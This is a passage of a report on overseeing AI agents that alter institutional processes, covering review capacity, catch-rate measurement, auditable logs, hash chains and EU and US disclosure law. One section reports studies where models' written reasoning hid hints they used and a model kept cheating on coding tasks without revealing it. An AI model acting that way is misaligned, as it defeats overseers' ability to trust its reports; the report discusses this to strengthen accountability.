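If an insurer has 400 files a day to review at six minutes each, and a nurse can do six hours of careful reading a day, it needs seven nurses, plus cover for holidays and illness. With only three, it can give each file 2 minutes 42 seconds, or review 180 files properly and leave 220. A target of forty files an hour allows 90 seconds per file. Some US insurers have faced lawsuits over refusals that their doctors allegedly signed in seconds.

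Among UK organisations that use AI, 84% say they check its outputs and 67% report significant checking, according to government research cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The organisations reported this themselves, and "significant" could mean six minutes of checking or one. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, says review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". With three nurses and 400 files, the insurer could not make its reviews both timely and meaningful.

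Software teams have met the problem early because AI writes code faster than colleagues can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study of code review under an AI mandate, takes its title from this imbalance. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), based on data from more than 10,000 developers, Faros AI reported that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more code changes and that their review times rose by 91%. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the whole rise, since heavy users may differ in other ways, and Faros has a commercial interest because it sells software for monitoring engineering teams. But a bank whose agent starts drafting twice as many rules should expect a similar rise in review times.

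The cost of review is easier to judge per error caught. If the AI is wrong in 1% of the insurer's 400 files and reviewers catch three of the four errors, they spend about 13 hours, or £400 at £30 an hour, for each error they catch. That is worth paying to prevent a patient from missing an infusion, but not to prevent a reminder from going out on the wrong day. As with change tiers, the institution should save its review hours for errors that do serious harm.

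*Before launch, the owner sets the minimum time for a review. The process may not produce more cases than its reviewers can handle at that pace.*

Under this rule, the AI slows down when the review queue grows, whereas most departments have reviewers work faster. Delay also harms people, particularly in healthcare, so the rule should let urgent cases go first, and the owner should ask for more staff before a queue forms.

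### Five ways to arrange the work

The staff times below are for the same department, which handles 400 files a day. All except the six-minute review are assumptions that an institution should replace with its own figures.

| Design | How it works | Extra cost a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | The reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's answer, on one file in ten | 2.7 hours, at four extra minutes a file | She may defend her first view when the AI is right |
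| Planted errors | Software mixes in four files with known mistakes | 24 minutes, plus preparation | The planted mistakes may not resemble real ones |
| Second reviewer | Another person reviews every file separately | 40 hours | Both may miss the same errors |
| Random deep checks | An expert spends half an hour on each of ten accepted files | 5 hours | Most errors will lie outside the sample |
| Protected time | Every file gets its six minutes, with no speed target | None beyond the original 40 hours | Time alone does not make anyone disagree |

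There is direct evidence for asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo et al., 2024), participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement. A reviewer who has already recorded a decision has to notice when the AI's answer is different.

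*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with doctors that found no significant advantage from judging first. The trial gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and a language model that compared its opinion with theirs. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did. Both groups beat clinicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, so the trial mostly tested how well doctors use good advice. Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice, which matters more for catching errors. Having trained staff judge first also provides an independent record of how often they disagree with the AI, so it is worth doing on a sample of cases even if it improves few decisions.

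In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment with 199 participants to test several designs that force people to think before they accept an AI's answer. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. Staff who dislike a step tend to find a way round it, so an insurer should check that nurses aren't typing "approve" into the first box of every file.

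A second reviewer is the most expensive option and adds less than a simple calculation would imply. If each reviewer misses 25% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 6.25%. But suppose 15 of every 100 errors can't be detected from the file because a hospital left out a document. Each reviewer misses those 15 and 10 of the other 85. Even if their misses among the other 85 are independent, both miss about 16 in total, so the second reviewer catches less than half of the errors the first missed. The second reviewer should see neither the first's decision nor the AI's answer, or both may repeat the same mistake. For most processes, it makes sense to use a second reviewer only for serious refusals.

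Airport security software has long planted images of weapons in X-rays of real bags, then told screeners whether they caught them. One reason is that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post critical of Article 14, argues that more accurate AI systems are harder to supervise. As an AI agent improves, its reviewers may therefore become worse at catching the errors that remain.

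A planted file that is wrongly approved could harm a patient if the approval reaches the live system, so the files should describe invented people and the software should withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer decides. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will start refusing anything doubtful, including honest patients' requests.

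Protected time for review has less experimental support than judgement-first review, but the other designs depend on it. A reviewer with only 90 seconds will miss planted errors as well as real ones. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the ICO's advice that reviewers must feel confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Managers penalise a nurse for overriding if they ask her to justify every override but never ask her to justify agreeing with the system.

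A sensible combination for a large department is to protect reviewers' time throughout, plant errors every day, and take small random samples for deep checks and for reviews in which staff make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output. A small department could begin with protected time and a few deep checks a week.

### Measuring the catch rate

The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct. If they face *k* planted errors and catch a share *p*, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

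*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *k*).

If the insurer plants four files a day, it collects 40 results in ten working days. If its nurses catch 30, the rate is 75%, with a confidence interval of about 62% to 88%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 60% to 86%. If they have caught 120 of 160 after eight weeks, Wilson's method gives 68% to 81%, so four times as many tests roughly halve the uncertainty.

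An average can hide a weak reviewer. Suppose four nurses each saw ten of the 40 planted errors. If three caught nine each and the fourth caught three, the total would still be 30. The insurer should help the fourth nurse, who may have been covering an unfamiliar specialty. It should also break the results down by type of error, since an average can hide a type that reviewers often miss. Finally, it needs to count how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, because someone who rejects every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate.

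Many institutions report the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the reviewer overrules the AI. A low rate could mean that the AI is accurate or that reviewers aren't reading the cases.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 180 | 180 |
| Correct answers they wrongly overturn | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 90% | 90% |
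| Catch rate | 90% | 18% |
| Errors that reach people | 20 | 820 |

Like the radiologists, both teams override 2% of cases, and nine in ten of those overrides are right. The teams differ only in the cases they accepted, so an institution can't distinguish them by their override records. Random deep checks examine those accepted cases. An expert who checks 300 of them should find about 25 errors if Team B accepted them, and probably one or none if Team A did. At ten checks a day, this takes six weeks. The checks also cover real errors, which planted errors may not closely resemble, so an institution should compare the results of the two methods and redesign its planted errors if the results disagree.

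A low override rate can still cause legal trouble. The ICO warned in 2019 that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Setting a quota for overrides would only produce wrong ones. A measured catch rate and a record of what reviewers looked at in each case are better evidence that they do their job.

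*The institution measures its reviewers' catch rate before launch and at least every three months. If the lower end of the interval falls below the limit the owner has set, the institution may not count human review as a safeguard for that process until the rate recovers.*

An owner who can no longer rely on human review as a safeguard has to slow the process down, add another check or switch to the fallback. The minimum catch rate should depend on how much harm a missed error would do. A 60% catch rate might be enough for marketing letters, but an insurer that relied on it for treatment refusals would let through two in five wrong refusals.

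The same test works for people who approve process changes, but it gives weaker results. Once a month, a colleague outside the project could slip a faulty rule into the fraud agent's drafts, such as one that would block the first payments of newly arrived students. The fraud team should see each draft beside a sample of the past payments it would have stopped, because the rule's wording might not reveal that it affects these students. If the team catches nine of the 12 planted rules in a year, the 95% Wilson interval for its true catch rate is 47% to 91%. That range is too wide for the bank to treat the team's approval as proof that a rule is safe, so every rule that blocks payments still needs a shadow run and a staged release.

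## Keeping records from which events can be reconstructed

Some faulty changes will get past the reviewers, the shadow run and the staged release. When someone complains months later, the institution has to work out what happened from whatever records it kept. It can test its audit records beforehand by asking an outsider to establish from them alone what changed, whether the change was permitted, who approved it and which people it affected.

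A university that overwrites the old settings of its marking workflow, as in the earlier example, fails this test. If it keeps the settings but not the change plan in force at the time, an examiner can't tell whether the plan allowed the change. An approval from a shared "admin" account doesn't show who gave it. If the university doesn't record which version of the workflow handled each essay, it may know that a bad rule ran for six weeks but not whose marks to check.

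*For every process change, the institution keeps a record from which an outsider can establish what changed, whether it was permitted, who approved it and which cases it affected, without help from the people who run the process.*

A colleague from another department can test the records every few months by trying to reconstruct five past cases chosen at random. Recording how long this takes is useful, because a record that takes three weeks to piece together will be little use during an incident.

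### Five properties of an auditable agent

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give a more formal version of the test. They write the result of an audit as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*),

where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding that it complied with a rule or broke it, *r* whoever was responsible and *σ* the protection against altered evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the agent's records:

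- *Action recoverability*: the record contains enough detail to reconstruct each action. An entry for a database search fails if it leaves out the search terms and the results.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: the record includes what happened around the action, such as refusals, retries and approvals.
- *Policy checkability*: an examiner can decide from the record whether the action followed the rules.
- *Responsibility attribution*: the record links the action to everyone and everything that led to it, from the person who gave the instruction to the tool that carried it out.
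- *Evidence integrity*: nobody can alter the record without leaving a trace.

Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content and a person approves the second attempt. If the log records only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it normally or bypassed the block.

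Checking a log against a policy rule can return "complied", "broke the rule" or "undecidable". The result will always be "undecidable" if the log's format lacks a field that the rule depends on. Suppose a bank forbids its agent to install a rule before the owner approves it, but the log has no field for the time of approval. The bank can't tell from the log whether the agent obeyed, however many entries it has. An institution should therefore list the fields needed to check each of its rules and add any that are missing before launch.

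The paper's evidence is uneven. The researchers scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. They argue that software with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That may be so, but a program with a security weakness can still keep a detailed log, so an institution can learn little about record-keeping from the count.

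Their performance measurements are more useful. They tested Aegis, software that intercepts each of an agent's actions, checks it against the rules and writes a protected record before the action takes effect. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Its records identified which agent carried out an action, but not the full chain of agents that had passed the task along.

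The researchers also tried to identify which agent had written each part of a text when no log survived, using statistical patterns hidden in the agents' wording. After they removed all identifying information, the method was only 22% to 24% accurate. It might help an investigation, but it cannot replace a log.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three tools are their own and that they have not fully audited a working system. Independent tests might find a delay longer than 8.3 milliseconds, but most users wouldn't notice unless it were a hundred times longer.

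The paper also proposes an *Auditability Card*, a short form with six questions about an agent's records. Before signing a contract, an institution could have each vendor complete one. The right-hand column gives invented answers that should worry a buyer.

| Question on the card | A worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Conversations with users, but not changes to settings |
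| Which phases of its work do the records cover? | Completed steps only |
| Which rules can software check against the records? | None, though staff can search the logs by hand |
| How much of the chain of responsibility can an examiner trace? | As far as a shared account |
| What protects the records from alteration? | A password |
| What happens if logs are missing or separated from the case? | The vendor has not considered it |

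In their system's card, the researchers acknowledge that Aegis has no built-in way to recover missing logs. This disclosure is useful because it lets the buyer plan for the gap.

### What ordinary logs leave out

An agent can produce extensive logs that still don't let an auditor reconstruct how it handled a particular case. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents they deployed to check applicants' identities for a US consumer credit product. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas the previous process had typically taken two or three days. The agents' tools logged every call well enough for engineers to find faults, but the entries did not include the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected application could not reliably find which documents the agents had retrieved or which checks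 they had run.

The team solved this by requiring every tool call to carry the case number. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the whole chain of calls from that number alone. But the team had to alter and retest every existing tool, so an institution will save money by requiring the case number before anyone builds the tools.

The same team's reference design has two other features worth copying. The software numbers the entries for each case consecutively, so a missing entry leaves a gap. It also writes one entry before a tool runs and another when the tool finishes. If the system crashes in between, the unmatched first entry shows that a tool run had started.

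In another failure, the agents applied an outdated policy. The lender's compliance staff had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but nobody had yet approved the new text for the agents to use, so they kept requiring the check from those applicants. Internal auditors found the problem, which operational monitoring had missed. The record of each decision should therefore include the policy version used, so that staff can find everyone affected by an outdated one.

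This evidence comes from one deployment, described by the people who built it, and its audit records are confidential. The account of the missing case numbers is still credible because the builders are reporting a fault in their own system.

### One complete record

Suppose a university sends an essay to a second marker if the first mark is within three marks of a grade boundary, and its AI agent proposes narrowing that margin to two. The last column shows what an ordinary debugging log would probably include, judging from the gaps that the two papers describe, though products differ.

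| Field | Entry | In a debugging log? |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Margin for second marking is now 2 marks instead of 3 | Partly: the new value |
| Purpose | Clear the backlog before the exam board meets | No |
| Model and instructions | Model version 4.2; instructions version 6, with full text | Partly: the model's name |
| Data | 1,200 essays that had second marks last year | No |
| Tools | Read the marks database, ran a simulation, changed one setting | Yes |
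| Earlier attempts | Agent tried a margin of 1 mark; software refused it as outside the agent's range | Partly: an error message |
| Options rejected | Hire two more markers; second-mark a random tenth of essays | No |
| Permission | 10 points, with 3 for severity, so the owner must approve; fixed software rules assigned the tier | No |
| Tests | New margin leaves out 340 of the 1,200 essays; second marking had changed the grade of 6 of them; limit set beforehand was 8 | No |
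| Approver | Head of assessment, by name, 2 March, 14:20; had the test report and the 6 essays for 35 minutes | No |
| Start | 3 March, 09:00; agent installed workflow version 15 | Yes |
| Cases touched | Numbers of the 1,740 essays handled by 30 April; 122 went without a second marking that version 14 would have required | No |
| Rollback point | Workflow version 14; staff practised the return on 27 February | No |

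A debugging log helps an engineer find out why software stopped working, but it would hold little of interest to a student who thinks her mark is unfair when the software worked. If her essay got 57 on 10 March and the grade boundary is 60, the full record shows that version 15 of the marking system handled it and that version 14 would have sent it to a second marker.

The record also makes rollback faster. If the university withdraws the change, staff can second-mark just the 122 essays that missed this step, which would take about 41 hours at 20 minutes each. Without the record, they would have to second-mark all 1,740, which would take 580 hours.

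Software can fill in most of these fields as the events happen, but people need to add the purpose and the approval. The approver's entry includes what she saw and how long she had to decide, because a name alone would make her easy to blame. The rejected options should come from the simulations the agent ran, since a summary it writes afterwards may include options it never tested.

Daya and colleagues describe a similar set of records at Zafin, the banking software supplier. For each change an agent makes to the company's code, the system stores the plan, a transcript of each step, the test results and an explanation of what changed. It also records the time of every human approval. A company can therefore produce such records routinely, at least for software changes, though the paper does not test whether an outsider could reconstruct events from them.

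### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as Guda and colleagues note. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents they already hold under financial services law.

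The words "under its control" matter when an institution rents an agent from a vendor. If the logs stay on the vendor's computers, the institution may have no logs to keep, and its access to them depends on the contract.

These duties fall well short of the complete record above. They apply only to high-risk systems, so they may not cover a fraud-detection agent. They concern events in the AI system and do not explicitly require the name of the person who approved a change to the institution's process. The Act lists specific record contents only for remote biometric identification. According to *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German electrical engineering association, these include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

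Six months is also too short for many disputes. If a lender's agent changes a rule in January and the rule runs for two years, in July the lender could delete the evidence of the rule's approval and keep using the rule to refuse people for another 18 months.

A technical standard should eventually make the logging duty more specific. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, put out a draft for comment, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has sections on storage, privacy, log protection and events that may indicate a substantial modification. The draft is not yet a European standard and may change. It relies on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). In the version that VDE summarised, the international draft covers errors, retries, fallbacks and human interventions, but prescribes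 no fixed format.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards by skipping the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation would then be left for the next version, so the first may contain faults that people have already pointed out.

The European Commission must still approve a published standard, checking it against the AI Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. After that, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The first AI Act standard to reach this stage deals with quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the high-risk duties will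 start on their fixed dates even if the logging standard is late. Institutions that buy agents before then should put the log fields they need into the contract.

### How a chain of hashes exposes tampering

A record is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can rewrite it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection against tampering. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, the system lets users add entries but not change them. The two highest levels use hashes and digital signatures.

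A *hash* is a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a good method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. In a chain, the software calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash together:

*h*ᵢ = H(record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

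Suppose the university's log has five records, and the third shows that the agent installed a change on 3 March, a day before the owner approved it. Someone later alters the approval date to 2 March.

1. An examiner recalculates *h*₃ from the altered record. It does not match the stored *h*₃, so the tampering is obvious.
2. To hide it, the tamperer replaces the stored *h*₃ with the new value. Now *h*₄ fails, because the software calculated it from the old *h*₃.
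3. The tamperer recalculates *h*₄ and *h*₅ as well. The whole chain is consistent again, and the false date passes every check inside it.
4. But the university sent *h*₅ to an outside body on the day the software created it. The examiner compares that copy with the new *h*₅, and they differ.

Protection against rewritten records depends on a copy of their hash being held outside the institution. Digital signatures let outsiders check who vouched for a record, but an institution that holds its own signing key can also sign falsified records. Sending out one hash a day takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the records' contents.

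*Software writes the audit record as events happen. Neither the AI agent nor the team that runs the process can edit it, and a body outside the institution receives the latest hash every day.*

Even a perfect hash chain shows only that nobody has altered the records since the last copy went out, not that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If each sub-postmaster had held a daily hash of the branch's accounts, they could have exposed later changes to past entries. They could not have used the hashes to expose the false shortfalls that Horizon's faults created, because the software would have added those to the chain like any other entry.

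A chain also cannot reveal an action that never reached the log. Guda and colleagues prove that their check of a case's records detects every breach of their five control rules, but the proof assumes that every action passes through the software that writes the log. If an agent can reach a live system by another route, the records may look complete but omit what it did there. The institution has to block such routes by restricting the agent's access rights. A complete record can also describe a bad decision, so the second-marking change may be fully documented and still unfair.

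### Why an AI's stated reasons are weak evidence

If the head of assessment asks the agent why it chose a margin of two marks, the agent will produce a fluent answer. But a language model generates that answer the same way it generates any other text, so the answer may not match the computation behind the choice.

AI developers have tested how far a model's written reasoning can differ from how it actually reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put hints about the answer in test questions. In most cases where the model had evidently used a hint, its written reasoning did not mention it. OpenAI reported in the same year that reading a model's reasoning helped catch it cheating on programming tasks. But when the company trained a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, the model could go on cheating without any sign of it in the text. Developers have since replaced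 the models in these tests, and newer ones may behave differently, so an institution cannot assume either that its agent's explanations are accurate or that they are false.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes "reasoning traces" among the records that support accountability. It illustrates the framework with an email agent but doesn't test whether the agent's traces are accurate. Keeping the traces makes sense because they might help an investigator notice that the agent relied on the wrong document, which the investigator would then need to check against the logged actions.

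A better way to find out what influenced a choice is to run the agent again with one thing changed. Suppose the agent explains that it narrowed the margin because of the backlog. Staff could give it the same task 20 times with the backlog figures and 20 times without. If it chooses a margin of two marks in 18 runs with the figures and 17 without, the backlog probably had little to do with it. If it chooses two marks in only 3 of the runs without the figures, the explanation is much more plausible. The test requires the same model version, instructions and data, which is one reason to record them. Vendors retire old versions, so staff should run the test soon after an incident.

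People misreport their reasons too, which is partly why the owner's approval has to include the results that would make her withdraw the change.

*The record marks the AI's explanation as AI output. The institution does not use it as the only evidence of why a change was made or a person was refused.*

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Full logging copies a lot of personal information. Data protection law requires institutions to keep no more than they need, and a log that combines patients' files with nurses' decisions would be valuable to a thief. Nian and colleagues recognise the conflict and suggest recording selectively, but they have not worked out how much an institution can leave out before an audit fails.

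One solution is to keep personal details from the agent. In the credit deployment, software extracted the necessary fields from each document and removed personal details or replaced them with codes before anything reached the language model. The table linking codes to people stayed inside the lender's systems. But the agents could not decide cases that depended on information outside those fields, so people had to decide them.

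Removing an old record from a chain of hashes would break the chain. To be able to delete personal data, an institution can store it separately and put only a hash of it in the chain. A plain hash of a birth date would not conceal the date, since a computer can try all 36,500 or so dates in a century almost instantly. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this. Once the institution deletes both the data and the number, the chain remains intact and the hash no longer reveals the date. Regulators may not all accept this as full deletion, so the institution should ask first.

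Storage costs depend mostly on how much the institution keeps about each case. A bank with 20 million payments a day might store 200 bytes for each, enough for a payment number, the rule version and the result. That comes to 4 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year, which fits on a single disk. If the bank stored 100 kilobytes of context for every payment, it would need 730 terabytes a year. Process changes are much rarer than payments, so the bank can record each one in full.

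This suggests keeping full detail on every change, a short entry for every case, and full case files only for serious refusals and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because errors also occur in cases that nobody thought were serious.

*The institution keeps the record of a process change while the process runs, and afterwards for as long as anyone affected could bring a claim. It deletes detailed case files sooner, unless a dispute or investigation is open.*

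In England, for example, people usually have six years to sue for breach of contract. An institution that keeps its short case entries for the same period can still identify who was affected after it deletes the detailed files.

Vendors may object that a full record would reveal trade secrets, such as the instructions they give their agents, which justifies restricting who can read the record but not leaving the information out. A vendor could give the institution a hash of each new version of its instructions and deposit the text with a neutral third party. In a dispute, an examiner bound by confidentiality could read the text and check it against the hash to confirm that the vendor had not substituted a more favorable version. The bank also needs to limit which of its own staff can read the full record of its fraud rules.

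## Telling affected people and regulators

Good records help a refused borrower only if she knows enough to ask about them. In the earlier example, the lending agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and an applicant with a short credit history scored 58 against a threshold of 60. Suppose that until 1 September the agent subtracted only 0.8 times the uncertainty, which would have given her 60.4 and a loan. On that date, with the owner's approval, it starts subtracting the full amount. She applies on 14 September and is refused.

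An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know what happened, why, and how to contest it. The regulator needs to know what the lender changed and at what risk, including how many more people it now refuses and how it tested the change. The public, including debt advisers and journalists, needs to know that the process exists and how it performs, for example how often staff reverse its refusals. A single document for all three would probably make the reason for the refusal hard to find among test results, or give the regulator too little to judge the risk.

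### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a US lender that refuses credit to send an *adverse action notice*. The lender generally has 30 days and must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance bureau, sets no fixed number of reasons.

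The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI may not tick reasons on the bureau's sample form unless those were the real ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give accurate reasons because Regulation B itself requires it, and Guda and colleagues note that the 2026 amendments left this requirement unchanged.

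Those amendments did remove another protection, the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a neutral-looking rule that falls more heavily on a protected group. The removal took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a federal lawsuit to vacate the amendments, and Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported in August that the case was proceeding on a long schedule. If the lender's new margin mostly excluded one ethnic group, members of that group would now find it harder to challenge the pattern under Regulation B. Their notices would not reveal the pattern, since each gives only one person's reasons.

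Colorado plans similar notices for other fields, including employment, housing and healthcare. Under draft rules of 11 August 2026, a deployer would have to explain the automated system's role in an adverse outcome and the principal reasons for it. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that a generic reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. The rules may change after a hearing on 26 October (Byte Back, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state completes the rules by then. It replaces a 2024 law and, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes, drops that law's impact assessments and risk-management programmes, so Colorado will rely more on explaining adverse outcomes than on examining systems beforehand.

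### What counts as an explanation in the EU

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by the court thought she should get her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result.

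In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles a person to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one the credit agency had described to them, the agency also had to explain the difference.

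This right covers only automated decisions in the GDPR's sense, so it may not apply when an institution's reviewers properly consider each case. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases, because it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if a person made the final decision. Someone who is significantly affected by the decision, and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

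Three other articles of the Act require disclosure without a request, with some exceptions:

- Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.
- Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use AI to score credit, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and send the results to the authority that supervises the market.
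- Article 49 requires providers to register Annex III systems in an EU database, and public authorities to register their use of them.

The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes made by the July 2026 amendments. The list does not mention these four articles, so their wording is probably unchanged. All four depend on the high-risk rules, which start to apply to Annex III uses on 2 December 2027.

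### How a process can change without notice

These duties mostly apply to a decision about one person or to an AI system. The lender in the example changed only the size of a margin, not its system or its threshold.

| Duty | What it attaches to | Does the new margin trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B notice | One refusal | No. The applicant learns the reason, but not that the rule is new |
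| GDPR explanation | One automated decision, on request | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | The use of a system on a person | No. She learns only that the lender uses it |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The first use of a system | Partly. The lender must update an assessment that is out of date |
| AI Act, Article 49 | A system, or a public authority's use of it | Only if the registered details change |
| AI Act, Article 86 | One decision, on request | No |

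Article 27 comes closest to covering a process change, because the assessment must describe the processes in which the deployer will use the system. But the deployer decides whether that description is out of date. It does not have to tell applicants about a change, and the article does not expressly require it to send the authority an update.

### A one-page change notice

The notice below would close most of the gap. Its figures are invented and assume that 1,500 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants have short credit histories.

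| Item | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| What is changing | We will give more weight to a short credit history when we assess loan applications | Everyone |
| When | From 1 September 2026 | Everyone |
| Why | Missed payments by borrowers with less than two years of history rose from 4% to 6% | Everyone |
| Who decided | An AI agent proposed the change; the head of consumer lending approved it | Everyone |
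| Who is affected | Applicants with less than two years of history; we expect to approve 36% of them instead of 48% | Everyone |
| What you can do | Send us details of accounts missing from your credit report, or ask a person to review a refusal | Everyone |
| When we will withdraw it | If we approve fewer than 33% of this group in any month | Everyone |
| Exact change | Multiplier on uncertainty rises from 0.8 to 1; threshold stays at 60 | Regulator |
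| Tests and remaining risk | In a shadow run on 10,000 applications, the new rule refused 200 more, 180 of them from this group; we do not know how many would have repaid | Regulator |

A lender will most want to leave out the last entry, because it would show the regulator that the lender expects to turn away some people who would have repaid and cannot yet estimate how many.

*Before a process change that needs the owner's approval takes effect, the institution completes a change notice and publishes the parts meant for everyone. It sends the full notice to its regulator if the change could seriously harm someone, and otherwise on request. It writes directly to anyone who may lose something they already have.*

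The insurer in the earlier example knows which 60 patients would have to renew their infusions more often, so it can write to each of them before the change. A lender cannot write to people who have not yet applied, so it has to publish a notice and mention the change in its refusal letters. If an emergency rule takes effect before anyone can write a notice, it should go out when the owner decides whether to keep the rule.

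The workload is modest for the institution. In the earlier example, the agent proposed 200 changes a month, and only ten needed individual approval. A quarterly summary could cover the changes made under a pre-approved plan. But a regulator that received ten notices a month from each of 300 lenders would have 3,000 to read, so under the rule it automatically receives only the most serious ones.

### Rewriting a refusal letter

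Many refusals read like this:

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan. Your application did not meet our internal lending standards, and your score was below the level we require.

Neither reason would satisfy Regulation B. A short phrase such as "limited credit history" probably would, but it would not tell the applicant how close she came or what to do next. A better letter would be:

> On 14 September 2026 we refused your application for a $5,000 loan. The main reason is that your credit history covers only 14 months, so we could not predict your repayments with enough confidence. If it had covered 24 months and everything else had been the same, we would have approved the loan. Our software made this decision under a rule we introduced on 1 September. We would have approved your application under our previous rule, and we may change the rule again before you next apply. We enclose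 the credit report we used, dated 12 September. If it leaves out any accounts, including accounts abroad, you can send us the details by 14 October. A member of staff who can reverse the decision will reply within ten working days.

A real US letter must also include the standard notice of the applicant's rights under the Act, and further disclosures if a credit agency's score contributed to the refusal.

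To write this letter, the lender must have recorded the data it used, the date it received them and the version of the process that decided the case. It also needs working copies of the old and new versions. Software can then find the 24-month figure by rerunning the application with longer and longer histories until the result changes. It can also run the application once through the old version to see whether that version would have approved the loan.

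None of the duties above clearly requires the sentence about the previous rule. Lenders will dislike it because it invites complaints, but without it the applicant wouldn't know that she was refused because of a recent rule change rather than anything she did. She also needs the warning that the rule may change again. Otherwise, she might wait ten months to reach 24 months of history and find that the agent now requires 30.

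### What public registers have achieved

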